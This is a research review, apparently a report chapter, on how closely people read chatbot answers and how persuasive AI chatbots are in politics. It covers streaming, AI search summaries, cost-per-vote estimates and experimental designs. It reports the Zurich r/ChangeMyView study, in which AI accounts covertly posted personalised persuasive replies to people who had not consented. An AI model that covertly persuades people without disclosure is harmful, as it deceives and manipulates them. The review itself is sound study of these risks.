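In most eye-tracking studies, people worked on tasks that researchers had set. Chatbot logs come closer to everyday reading because they record people who asked their own questions and could leave at any point. But the logs contain only messages and their times, so researchers have to infer how much of each answer people read.

### How long everyday answers are

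Two large public datasets show how much text chatbots give people. The ShareChat dataset (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people made public with the share buttons on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The WildChat dataset contains 3.2 million conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let researchers collect their chats.

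Yan and colleagues measured replies in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, and the approximate word counts and reading times below are based on that average.

| | ShareChat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 1,115 tokens | 520 tokens |
| Approximate length in English words | 840 | 390 |
| Time to read at 238 words a minute | 3 min 30 s | 1 min 40 s |
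| Median exchanges per conversation | 2 | 1 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The 600-word answer about road charging falls between the two averages, so its length is realistic. A typical reply is probably shorter than either average, because a few very long replies pull the averages up. In ShareChat, the standard deviation is 1,765 tokens, larger than the average. The word count for ShareChat is probably also too high, because only 62% of its conversations are in English and another 18% are in Japanese, which splits into more tokens than English. Length also varies by product, from an average of 573 tokens on Perplexity to 1,230 on ChatGPT.

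Neither dataset is a random sample of chatbot use. People tend to share conversations they found useful or impressive, and Yan and colleagues could collect only links the Internet Archive had saved. WildChat's users knew that researchers were collecting their chats, and many were probably not asking casual questions. Their messages averaged almost 2,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the replies, which suggests that some people pasted long documents or ready-made prompts. Both datasets end in 2025, so they may not represent the answers current models write.

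### What the gap before the next message can show

The time between an answer and the person's next message limits how much of the answer they can have read closely:

most words read closely = (seconds from the answer's first word to the next message − seconds spent typing) × 238 ÷ 60

Suppose the answer about road charging starts to appear on a reader's phone, and 60 seconds later the reader asks in ten words whether people with disabilities would have to pay. Typing this at 40 words a minute takes 15 seconds. That leaves 45 seconds for reading, enough for about 180 words, or 30% of the answer. Even a fast reader who managed 300 words a minute and spent no time typing could have read only half. These limits apply only to close reading, so the reader may still have skimmed the whole answer.

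Most chatbots *stream* their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so the clock has to start when the first words appear. Starting it only when the answer is complete would set the limit too low.

A long gap between an answer and the user's next message is weak evidence that the user read the whole answer. Someone who writes back after 26 minutes may have read it carefully and then had lunch, or read only the first line and gone into a meeting. Gaps can also grow for reasons unrelated to reading. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that WildChat users who had waited longer for a reply also took longer to write back, even among replies of similar length. When a reply took nearly three times as long as usual, the gap was about 19% longer, possibly because people had started doing something else while they waited.

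Most first answers in WildChat have no gap to measure, because people sent another message after only 17.6% of them, compared with 73.5% of later answers. People read some of the other 82% to the end and found them sufficient, and abandoned others after a sentence. People who write back could be unusually careful readers, or they could be asking about something the answer had already covered. Reading depth calculated from gaps may therefore be a poor guide to how much people read when they send one question and leave, as they do in more than half of WildChat conversations.

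### Longer answers and longer gaps

Yan and colleagues compared the length of each answer with the time before the person's next message. They had usable times only for ChatGPT and Grok. After they removed the longest 1% of gaps, the average gap was still 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) for ChatGPT and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) for Grok. Reading an average answer closely takes three or four minutes, so people must have spent much of this time on something else.

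The average gap rose with the length of the answer, fastest among short answers, and levelled off beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 characters (roughly 700 to 1,000 English words). If people read every word, each extra 100 words should add 25 seconds to the gap, however long the answer was. We would expect a plateau if people were willing to spend only a few minutes on an answer and skimmed or skipped the rest.

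However, people may copy very long answers, such as computer code or a draft report, into another program without reading them in the chat window. Long answers also take longer to stream, which gives people more time to read before the answer is complete. Extra reading time is also hard to detect among gaps that average 16 or 26 minutes. An answer of 1,500 words takes about two minutes longer to read than one of 1,000, and a few more people taking long breaks could hide that difference.

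The correlation between answer length and individual gaps was 0.034 for ChatGPT and 0.021 for Grok, so a straight-line relationship with length accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in gaps or less. The correlation could be this low even if everyone read every word, so it doesn't show that people leave long answers unread. For example, if answer length has a standard deviation of 500 words, the time needed to read the answers has a standard deviation of about 2.1 minutes. If the gaps have a standard deviation of an hour because people step away, and the time away is unrelated to length, the correlation would be 2.1 minutes divided by 60, or 0.035.

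Yan and colleagues reasonably conclude that an answer's length is a poor predictor of how long an individual takes to respond. The time between an answer and the reply can identify some people who replied too quickly to have read much, but it can't show how much of an answer people read on average.

### The same words, streamed or shown at once

How an answer appears on screen can change what people think of it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for the better one. From March 2026, the site saved money by sometimes reusing a stored answer when someone had already asked the same model the same question. It chose at random whether to show the stored answer or a new one.

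The site's developers meant to reveal stored answers gradually, but a software bug made them appear almost instantly. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers, which streamed onto the screen. Among votes that picked a winner, showing an answer almost instantly lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

The researchers also found 265 texts that had received such votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and when the text appeared at once they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. This comparison isn't randomised, but the result is close to that of the random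 draw.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer two explanations. People may value an answer more when they can watch the model apparently working on it, as earlier research found for travel websites that displayed their search for fares. If so, people used the visible writing as a shortcut for judging the answer, and they may have read just as much whether the text appeared gradually or all at once. Alternatively, text that appears at a readable pace may be easier to follow, while people skim a block that appears all at once. If so, they called the text incomplete because they had missed parts of it.

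The data can't separate the reading explanation from the visible-effort explanation. The penalty was about 19 points for answers under 300 characters, which leave little to skim, and 48 points for answers over 1,500 characters. A penalty that grows with length would support the reading explanation, but a more formal test found no clear relationship between penalty and length. Many of the repeated questions were also very simple, such as asking for the capital of France. The researchers suggest an experiment in which everyone gets the same answer, but some people see it appear at a readable pace and others see most of it arrive in a final burst. Half of the readers would also learn that software sets the pace regardless of the model's effort. If the readable pace had less of an advantage among people who knew this, visible effort would be the better explanation.

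Voting for an answer is different from agreeing with its argument, so these results don't show that streaming makes a case for road charging more persuasive. But they give persuasion researchers a reason to display messages as the chatbot they are studying would. Readers might give text less credit, and perhaps read it less carefully, when it appears all at once than when it is streamed.

Even when both answers streamed, compar:IA visitors were less likely to ask a second question after a longer wait, and slower answers were no more likely to win votes. Across 324,029 such conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were close to a minute or more. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a similar overall pattern in 4.4 million WildChat replies, although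 the results for first replies and for newer models were too uncertain to show an effect on their own.

These estimates adjust for length, so they concern delay rather than the amount of text. A model that pauses to reason before each reply may therefore have shorter conversations and fewer chances to persuade, even if people read each answer just as closely. But fewer follow-ups don't necessarily mean less reading, because people also stop when they have what they wanted.

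### What people do after an AI summary

Browsing records cover many people who never open a chatbot. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. Pew also analysed 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

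People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They closed the browser in 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Someone who closes the browser may have read the summary and found it sufficient, or may have ignored it. The median summary takes 17 seconds to read, so a person who leaves quickly could have done either. Google also produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and people asking a question may need fewer clicks anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted for the wording of each search and for individual habits, and the differences between searches with and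 without summaries remained. They caution that the data can't establish whether the summaries caused those differences.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides better evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the US and randomly assigned some to use a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked through to an average of 0.61 outside websites per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible. The share of these searches with no such click was 54% with the summary hidden and 72% with it visible. In a later article for the online magazine ProMarket, they put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%, slightly more than the 38% in their first draft.

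Removing the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with Google, and over 95% of participants said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Summaries can evidently replace visits to other websites even if few people notice when they are gone. People might not notice because they only glance at the summaries, but they also forget things they have read in full, and the extension left no empty space to show that something was missing.

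People also often search without clicking when no AI text appears. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another website. That figure covers all searches, including searches for quick facts such as the weather, so it doesn't measure the share of people who relied on an AI summary.

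### Time spent on AI answers at a newspaper

In an experiment in October and November 2024, the Washington Post randomly assigned people searching its website to get either ordinary results or the same results with an AI answer above them. The experiment recorded time as well as clicks. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers.

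Readers spent an average of 60.3 seconds on the search page per search without AI answers and 73.7 seconds with them. The AI text averaged about 56 words per search, which takes 14 seconds to read, so the extra 13.4 seconds was almost exactly enough to read the answers in full.

The match could be a coincidence. Readers might have spent less time on the ordinary results and more than 13 seconds on the answer, or they might have used the extra time to look through the cited articles. Lee and colleagues caution that their records show what information people received, not how fully they read it. But the times make it plausible that people read very short answers nearly to the end. Readers spent less time per word on longer texts. On the articles they opened, they spent 0.15 seconds per word, about 60% of the time close reading takes. A 600-word chatbot answer is closer in length to a news article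 than to a 56-word summary, so the article figure may be the better guide to how closely people read it.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that AI summaries alone explain the higher rate of closed browsers in Pew's panel. About 21% of searches at the newspaper ended the visit whether or not readers got an AI answer, though the share followed directly by another search rose from 10% to 22% when they did. The higher rate in Pew's data may partly reflect the kinds of question that produce summaries. People searching a newspaper's archive may also behave differently from people using Google.

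### What people say about their own reading

Surveys on whether people read AI answers in full are hard to find. Most surveys cover clicking on links instead. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey that Ipsos ran for an association of online publishers. In that survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% of people shown a Google search with an AI Overview.

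Reeves calls the tendency to go no further than an answer "stop here" behaviour, but the term doesn't distinguish people who finish the answer from people who stop partway through. It would cover someone who reads all 600 words about road charging without opening a source, as well as someone who reads only one line. The publishers also have a commercial interest in showing that AI companies are taking their readers.

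The survey illustrates a problem with asking people to predict their own behaviour. It estimated that an AI Overview reduces clicking by 18%, less than half the reduction Agarwal and Sen observed. The two studies covered different countries and measured clicking differently, so the gap may not come only from dishonesty or poor memory. Still, a survey about skimming would probably be at least as unreliable, because people may not notice which paragraphs they skipped. Asking people about a specific answer right after they close it, and checking what they remember, would be more informative than asking how they usually read.

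### What providers could measure

Chatbot companies could observe much more than public logs contain. WildChat and ShareChat don't record scrolling, and the public compar:IA data leave out unfinished answers, so they can't show how often people press the stop button. There are few public figures on how often people stop, regenerate or copy answers. The records below would all help, though none measures reading directly.

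| Record | What it would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest line shown on screen | The furthest point the person could have reached | Whether they read the text or scrolled past it |
| Time with the chat in the foreground | How much of a long gap they spent elsewhere | Whether they were looking at the screen |
| Answers stopped early | Where they cut the answer off | Whether they had seen enough or spotted a mistake |
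| Answers regenerated | That they wanted a different answer | How much of the first one they had read |
| Text copied | Which passages they used | Whether they read the passages before pasting them |
| Later visits to the same chat | Reading that the first visit misses | Whether they reread the answer or only looked for a detail |

Outside researchers can collect some of this data from volunteers. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to record every scroll on Google's results pages and in its conversational AI Mode, and they plan to analyse scroll depth in a later version of their paper. Many participants assigned to AI Mode dropped out or found ways around it, which made that part of the experiment hard to interpret. A similar extension could work on chatbot websites, but browser extensions don't work in phone apps, and people paid to install tracking software may not be typical users.

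Only a provider can measure scrolling and foreground time across all its users, including those on phones. It could also randomly give some people a shorter answer to the same kind of question and compare how far each group scrolled. In the ShareChat data, long answers tend to come from different tasks than short ones, and random assignment would remove that difference.

For estimates of persuasion, the most useful figures would cover political questions separately, since people may read an answer about road charging differently from a recipe or a block of code. A provider could group its answers to political questions by length and, without releasing any conversations, publish the share whose last paragraph appeared on screen and the median foreground time for each group.

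## What happens when people must choose to engage with a persuasive AI

Everyone in a chatbot log chose to open a chatbot and type something. Most voters have no reason to start a conversation with a political campaign's AI, so the campaign must first get them to, in Zaller's terms, receive its message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what that step would cost outside a survey.

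### Chatbots against campaign videos

They began with two ordinary survey experiments. In the first, in December 2024, they randomly assigned about 5,200 people recruited through Prolific to four groups. Two groups chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee state colleges charge local residents. The model introduced itself to one group as an AI and to the other as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. The third group watched a three-minute video in which a real teacher made the same case, and the fourth watched a video on an unrelated subject.

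The chatbot raised support for the policy by 15.5 percentage points and the video by 15.7. Among the 3,412 people who answered a second survey five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. Claiming to be human made the chatbot no more or less persuasive.

The second experiment, in March 2025, had 5,267 participants. It used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and covered three issues. This time the videos were campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

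| Position argued for | Effect of the chatbot | Effect of the video |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the adverts persuaded almost the same share of people. On the full five-point scale, the adverts did slightly better, by 0.06 points. In the typical chat, the model wrote 281 words, which take a little over a minute to read, about as long as the longest advert, and participants also had to type.

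More recent models have outperformed the adverts. When Chen and colleagues repeated the tuition comparison in August 2025 for their 2026 benchmark, four newer models averaged 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. The researchers attribute the change to improvements in the models' general abilities. But some of the gain may have come from longer messages, because the typical chat had grown to 614 words, whereas the earlier model had been instructed to keep each reply under about 60 words.

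### Inviting people to chat

In all of these experiments, participants had agreed to take part before they knew what the chatbot would say. Chen and colleagues wanted to find out how many people would talk to a chatbot without having already agreed to take part in an experiment. In February 2025, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to do so. A month later, they ran a second set of advertisements that offered a $1 gift card.

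| | Unpaid invitation | Invitation with $1 gift card |
|---|---|---|
| People or accounts that saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Conversations with at least one message from the person | 55 (0.4%) | 102 (1.2%) |
| Spending on advertisements | $199.74 | $96.35 |
| Spending on gift cards | None | $168 |

The unpaid advertisement drew 650 clicks, so more than 90% of them led to no message. The person at the bus stop who skims an answer about road charging is far more engaged than nearly everyone who saw the advertisement.

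Payment roughly tripled the share who typed something, but it also attracted people who wanted only the dollar. Of the 248 people who opened the paid survey, 59% said nothing to the chatbot. They saw only an opening line that named the topic and asked for their thoughts, without making an argument. The researchers bought 168 gift cards, so at least 66 went to people who had not sent a message. Only 73 people sent two or more messages, fewer than 1% of those who saw the advertisement. The typical participant in the survey experiments sent four.

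### The cost per vote

Chen and colleagues then worked out how much a campaign would have to spend to change one person's mind:

cost per vote = cost per conversation ÷ effect per conversation

The unpaid invitation cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model adds about 5 cents, bringing the total to $3.68 per conversation. They assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their first survey experiment, which they put at 5 percentage points. At that rate, twenty conversations would gain one supporter for $74.

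The paid invitation cost $264.35, or $2.59 for each of the 102 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, the total was $2.64 per conversation and $53 per vote. Counting only the 73 conversations with two or more messages raises the cost to about $73 per vote. Recruiting people through Prolific was cheapest, at $2.39 per conversation and $48 per vote. The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026).

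"Vote" is a loose term here because the experiments measured support for a policy rather than actual votes. The 5-point effect is also a little low for tuition. It matches the average across three questions about immigrants and college costs, but the effect on the tuition question alone was about 7 points after five weeks. Using 7 points would lower every cost by 29% and wouldn't change how the methods rank.

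For comparison, they estimated the cost of showing the teacher's video as an unskippable advert on YouTube. They had required survey participants to watch the video and told them to pay careful attention, so they expected it to be much less effective on YouTube. They assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would remain, or 0.05 percentage points. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. At 0.0005 votes per view, that comes to $100 per vote.

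On these figures, a chatbot is the cheaper way to persuade a voter, but a campaign would soon run out of people willing to chat. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, and chatting with all of them would gain 5,500 votes at the same rate of persuasion. Showing the paid invitation to 130 million American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues consider this a possible upper bound because people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, even if 99% of the adverts' effect were removed.

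### How much the comparison depends on the discount

The 1% figure came from a survey of experts. Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a 16-point survey effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advert they couldn't skip. The 12 who replied gave a median guess of 14%, or about 2 points, and their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess because persuasion in real campaigns often has minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about it. They applied no discount to the chatbot. The table shows the results if both methods keep 14% of the survey effect, or 0.7 points.

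| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per vote with 1% for video and 100% for chat | Cost per vote with 14% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chat, unpaid invitation | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chat, $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chat, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

If the same discount applies to both, whatever its size, a vote gained through an unpaid chat costs about 74 times as much as one gained through the advert, because the assumed survey effects are equal and a conversation costs 74 times as much as a view. Newer models reduce the gap only slightly. In the 2026 benchmark, they were about one and a half times as persuasive as the video on immigration.

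The chatbot's cost advantage could easily disappear, even if chats keep their full survey effect. At $74 per vote, the unpaid chats are cheaper than the advert only if the advert keeps less than about 1.4% of its effect. For the Prolific chats, the threshold is about 2.1%. By Google's own figures, non-skippable adverts cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the practitioners' figure of $50. At those prices, the advert would cost between $5 and $16 per vote even if it kept only 1% of its effect.

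There is still a good reason to discount the chats less than the video. The campaign pays for a YouTube view even if the viewer looks away, mutes the sound or leaves the room, and this presumably explains much of the experts' discount. Someone who types a reply to a chatbot has shown at least some attention, and the $3.68 already includes the cost of advertising to the 14,468 accounts that produced no conversation. Cutting the effect to 14% as well would partly count the same inattention twice.

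The chats probably keep less than 100% of their survey effect. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Of the 102 people who sent a message in the paid version, 29 never sent a second, so they may have read one short reply at most. People who accept an invitation to discuss immigration may also have firm views on it already. If the chats kept half their survey effect, the unpaid ones would cost $147 per vote, still well above the $7 for an advert at the median expert's discount.

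The 12 experts weren't asked about chatbots, and they guessed the effect after one day, whereas the cost calculation uses the effect after five weeks. The $526 figure is therefore useful for showing how sensitive the comparison is, but is a poor forecast of what a campaign would pay. Finding a better discount for the chats would require measuring the opinions of people recruited through Meta and comparing them with a control group recruited the same way.

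### Experiments that let people choose

Researchers who study partisan television have faced the same difficulty and have developed experiments that include the choice. Gaines and Kuklinski describe a simple version in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection* (2011). Researchers randomly assign participants to get the message, get something neutral, or choose between the two.

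Comparing the three groups separates the effect on people who would choose the message from the effect on people who would avoid it:

effect on choosers = (average in choice group − average in control group) ÷ share who choose the message

effect on avoiders = (average in message group − average in choice group) ÷ share who avoid it

The first formula works because the avoiders in the choice group see the same neutral material as the control group. Any difference between those two groups must come from the choosers, so dividing it by their share gives the effect per chooser. The second formula compares two groups in which the choosers see the message, so any difference must come from the avoiders, and dividing it by their share gives the effect per avoider.

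Suppose a study of the AI answer about road charging gives these invented results.

| Group | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets a neutral text | 48 |
| Everyone gets the answer about road charging | 56 |
| Each person chooses, and 20% pick road charging | 49 |

The persuasion effect is 8 points when everyone has to read the AI's answer. When people could choose, 20% read it, and average opinion across the whole group moved by 1 point. The effect on those who chose to read is therefore 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points. The other 7 points of the forced-exposure effect come from the 80% who avoided the answer, which makes the effect on them 7 ÷ 0.8, or 8.75 points. An experiment with forced exposure alone would therefore overstate the effect on the people who would read the answer in everyday life.

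Arceneaux and Johnson used designs of this kind to study cable news in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013). They found that partisan programmes had less effect when viewers could switch to entertainment, partly because political programmes had the most influence on people who preferred entertainment. As in Shen's experiments in China, forced exposure reached people who were unusually easy to persuade and would not normally have watched.

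People don't always choose what they say they prefer. To account for this, De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum, Berinsky and Yamamoto first recorded everyone's stated preference in *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), then randomly gave some people a free choice of programme and others an assigned one. The free-choice group shows how often stated preferences match behaviour. They found that partisan media could polarise both regular viewers and people who would not normally watch, so we can't safely assume that people who choose to watch are always harder to persuade.

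Something similar may hold for chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a trial in which participants had to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Beforehand, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. The support was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they had not. A person's reluctance to use a chatbot may therefore reduce some of its effects and leave others intact. However, emotional support is very different from an argument about road charging, and requiring people to chat every day is still forced exposure.

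This design also needs a fairly large share of people to choose the message, because dividing by that share multiplies the statistical error as well as the effect. If 20% choose it, the error grows fivefold. If 0.4% do, as with the unpaid Meta advertisement, the error grows about 260-fold, and no affordable sample would give a useful estimate. The design therefore works better in a survey where people pick among several chatbots or topics than with an unsolicited invitation on social media.

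### What people think of AI outreach

People might avoid a campaign's chatbot because it is an AI, because it wants to persuade them, or because they don't want to discuss politics with anyone. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, separated the first two reasons. In February and March 2026, they asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read a short description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

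Participants rated the prospect of a conversation on seven-point scales but did not have one. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the conversation would be with an AI rather than a human campaigner.

| Rating | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | No clear change (+0.02) | No clear change (−0.03) |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
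| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People disliked AI outreach on five of the six measures, but they were no less willing to take part in it. The samples were large enough to rule out a drop of more than about a fifth of a point. Willingness fell a little more when the outreach was meant to persuade, by 0.23 points in the UK and 0.18 in the US, though the US difference could be due to chance.

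This is some evidence that the low response to Chen and colleagues' invitations wasn't mainly an objection to AI. Average willingness was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, just below the middle of the scale, but only about one in 260 people who saw the unpaid advertisement typed anything. It takes no effort to say you are moderately interested, and people scrolling through social media have other things to look at. Willingness stated in a survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people a campaign's chatbot would reach.

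In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI outreach, compared with human outreach, than others did. A chatbot might reach some people who would never open the door to a canvasser. But AI outreach also increased people's intention to avoid the campaign in future, so a campaign that gets someone to talk to its chatbot once may find them harder to reach afterwards.

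Knowing that a chatbot aims to persuade can also weaken its effect on people who do talk to it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure using 60 policy positions from the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. In one version, a card shown before the chat revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. Disclosure reduced persuasion, but the researchers had deliberately picked positions on which AI had been especially persuasive, so the size of the reduction may differ on other issues.

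Campaigns' use of AI in text messages has begun to attract attention. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a July 2026 news report on the practice and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election by a vendor, which has a commercial interest in good results. It is still hard to find independent field trials that count how many voters reply to a campaign's AI and also measure the later opinions of everyone contacted.

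### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided paying or inviting people by using a Reddit forum where people were already asking for arguments. On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and others try to change it. If a reply succeeds, the original poster can award it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment in which researchers used accounts run with AI to comment on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the software wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before it went up. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to three groups. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which a language model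 had guessed from earlier posts. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies in the forum's own style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. Personalised replies succeeded about as often as generic ones, which fits the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that personal information adds little to persuasion.

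Unlike the paid participants in the other experiments, the people who received these replies had not agreed to be studied, and they did not know that an AI had written the replies. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many members were angry, and the researchers decided not to publish the full study.

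As evidence of persuasion outside a survey, the experiment has an obvious attraction, since nobody had to read anything or pass an attention check. But a delta is a reply, and several things have to happen before the poster writes one:

P(delta) = P(reads the comment) × P(changes their mind, having read it) × P(says so, having changed it)

Suppose 60% of posters read a generic AI comment properly and 80% of those it persuaded awarded a delta. The 17% delta rate would then mean that the comment persuaded about 35% of its readers. If every poster read the comment and everyone it persuaded awarded a delta, it would have persuaded 17% of its readers. The researchers recorded only the final outcome, so a poster's silence could mean that they skimmed the comment, rejected it or closed the page.

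They also discarded 583 posts that were later deleted, 55% of the total. Posters may have deleted some of these because of the replies they received. If so, excluding them could distort the result, just as excluding people who fail a late attention check does. If the three groups were about the same size, around 70 AI comments earned a delta, and counting every deleted post as a failure would lower the overall AI rate from about 15% to below 7%. The human rate would also fall if calculated this way, so the deletions don't overturn the comparison, but they leave the AI's success rate uncertain.

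People who post on r/ChangeMyView invite disagreement and expect to answer it, so they probably read replies more carefully than someone who gets an unexpected message from a campaign. The results therefore apply better to people who want to hear the other side than to the general public.

### Why paid studies might understate persuasion

The usual criticism of studies that pay participants is that they may exaggerate how persuasive AI is, because people engage with it less elsewhere. Simon makes this criticism in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. The criticism is stronger for a chatbot that approaches people uninvited than for one they already use.

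People who bring their own question may have a practical need for the answer. NPR's *Bringing a chatbot to the polls* (2026) discusses voters who ask chatbots for personal voter guides. A voter choosing between two unfamiliar candidates for a local office may read the answer more closely than a study participant assigned to discuss a random policy. In the study of Google's AI summaries, people scrolled further when the question concerned their health than when they wanted a discount code. The voter may also have little prior opinion of the candidates, so an answer that favors one is more likely to sway them.

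Such a voter probably isn't on guard against persuasion either, unlike study participants who know that the AI will argue with them. Hedrih suggests the opposite, that a chatbot may seem more neutral in a scientific study than elsewhere. The answer may depend on who runs the chatbot, since people will be warier of a political party's chatbot than of the one they use for recipes.

Repetition could matter more than either. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than adverts do because people spend so much more time with them. An AI that people talked to for many hours could therefore change opinions a great deal without being any more persuasive per minute than a human. The 28-day trial of emotional support required at least 140 minutes of conversation, about 15 times as long as a typical persuasive conversation in Hackenburg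 and colleagues' largest experiments. Researchers have done little to test this. Wardle (2026) notes that work on using language models to counter false beliefs has relied mainly on short-term changes in attitude.

Small effects can accumulate if they fade slowly. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, about 45% of the chatbot's effect on the tuition question remained after five weeks. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each week, about 85% of it carried over from one week to the next. At that rate, if a person skimmed one slanted answer a week and each moved them by 1 point, the total would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or nearly 7 points. That is close to the effect of a single careful reading in many studies with paid participants.

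That calculation favors the repetition argument because it assumes that every answer supports the same side and that the tenth adds as much as the first, although people may already have heard its arguments by then. Everyday use also covers recipes, code and homework, so a person may go weeks without asking about politics.

Nearly all of the $3.68 per conversation in the Meta test was spent finding someone willing to talk. A company that already has millions of users doesn't have to pay for that, and neither does anyone who tampers with its model, a danger Chen and colleagues raise in their 2026 benchmark. Running the model costs about 5 cents per conversation, the same as one view of the YouTube advert. That works out to $1 per vote at the full survey effect, or $7 at the experts' median discount. The number of votes would then depend mainly on how many users ask about politics and how much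 of the answer they read.

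## How to adjust a persuasion estimate for partial attention

To turn a laboratory estimate into a forecast for ordinary users, a researcher needs to know how far people read and how much each part of an answer persuades them. Suppose reading the whole answer about road charging moves opinion by 10 points, and that outside the laboratory 20% of the people who get the answer read everything, 50% read the first third and 30% read nothing. These numbers are invented, as are the variations on them in the calculations that follow.

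### The effect on everyone and the effect on readers

The *effect of assignment* is the average effect of offering people the answer, whether or not they read it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. The *effect among readers* is the average effect on people who read the answer because researchers offered it to them, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect.

In the simplest case, people either read all of an answer or ignore it. If 40% read it and move 10 points, and the other 60% don't move, the effect of assignment is 4 points. A researcher who knows only the 4 points and the 40% can recover the effect among readers by division:

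effect among readers = effect of assignment ÷ share who read

In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) set out the conditions for this adjustment to work. Assignment must be random. The answer must have no average effect on people who don't read it. The offer must not put off anyone who would otherwise have read the answer, and it can't if the control group has no way to see the answer. The researcher must also count the readers correctly.

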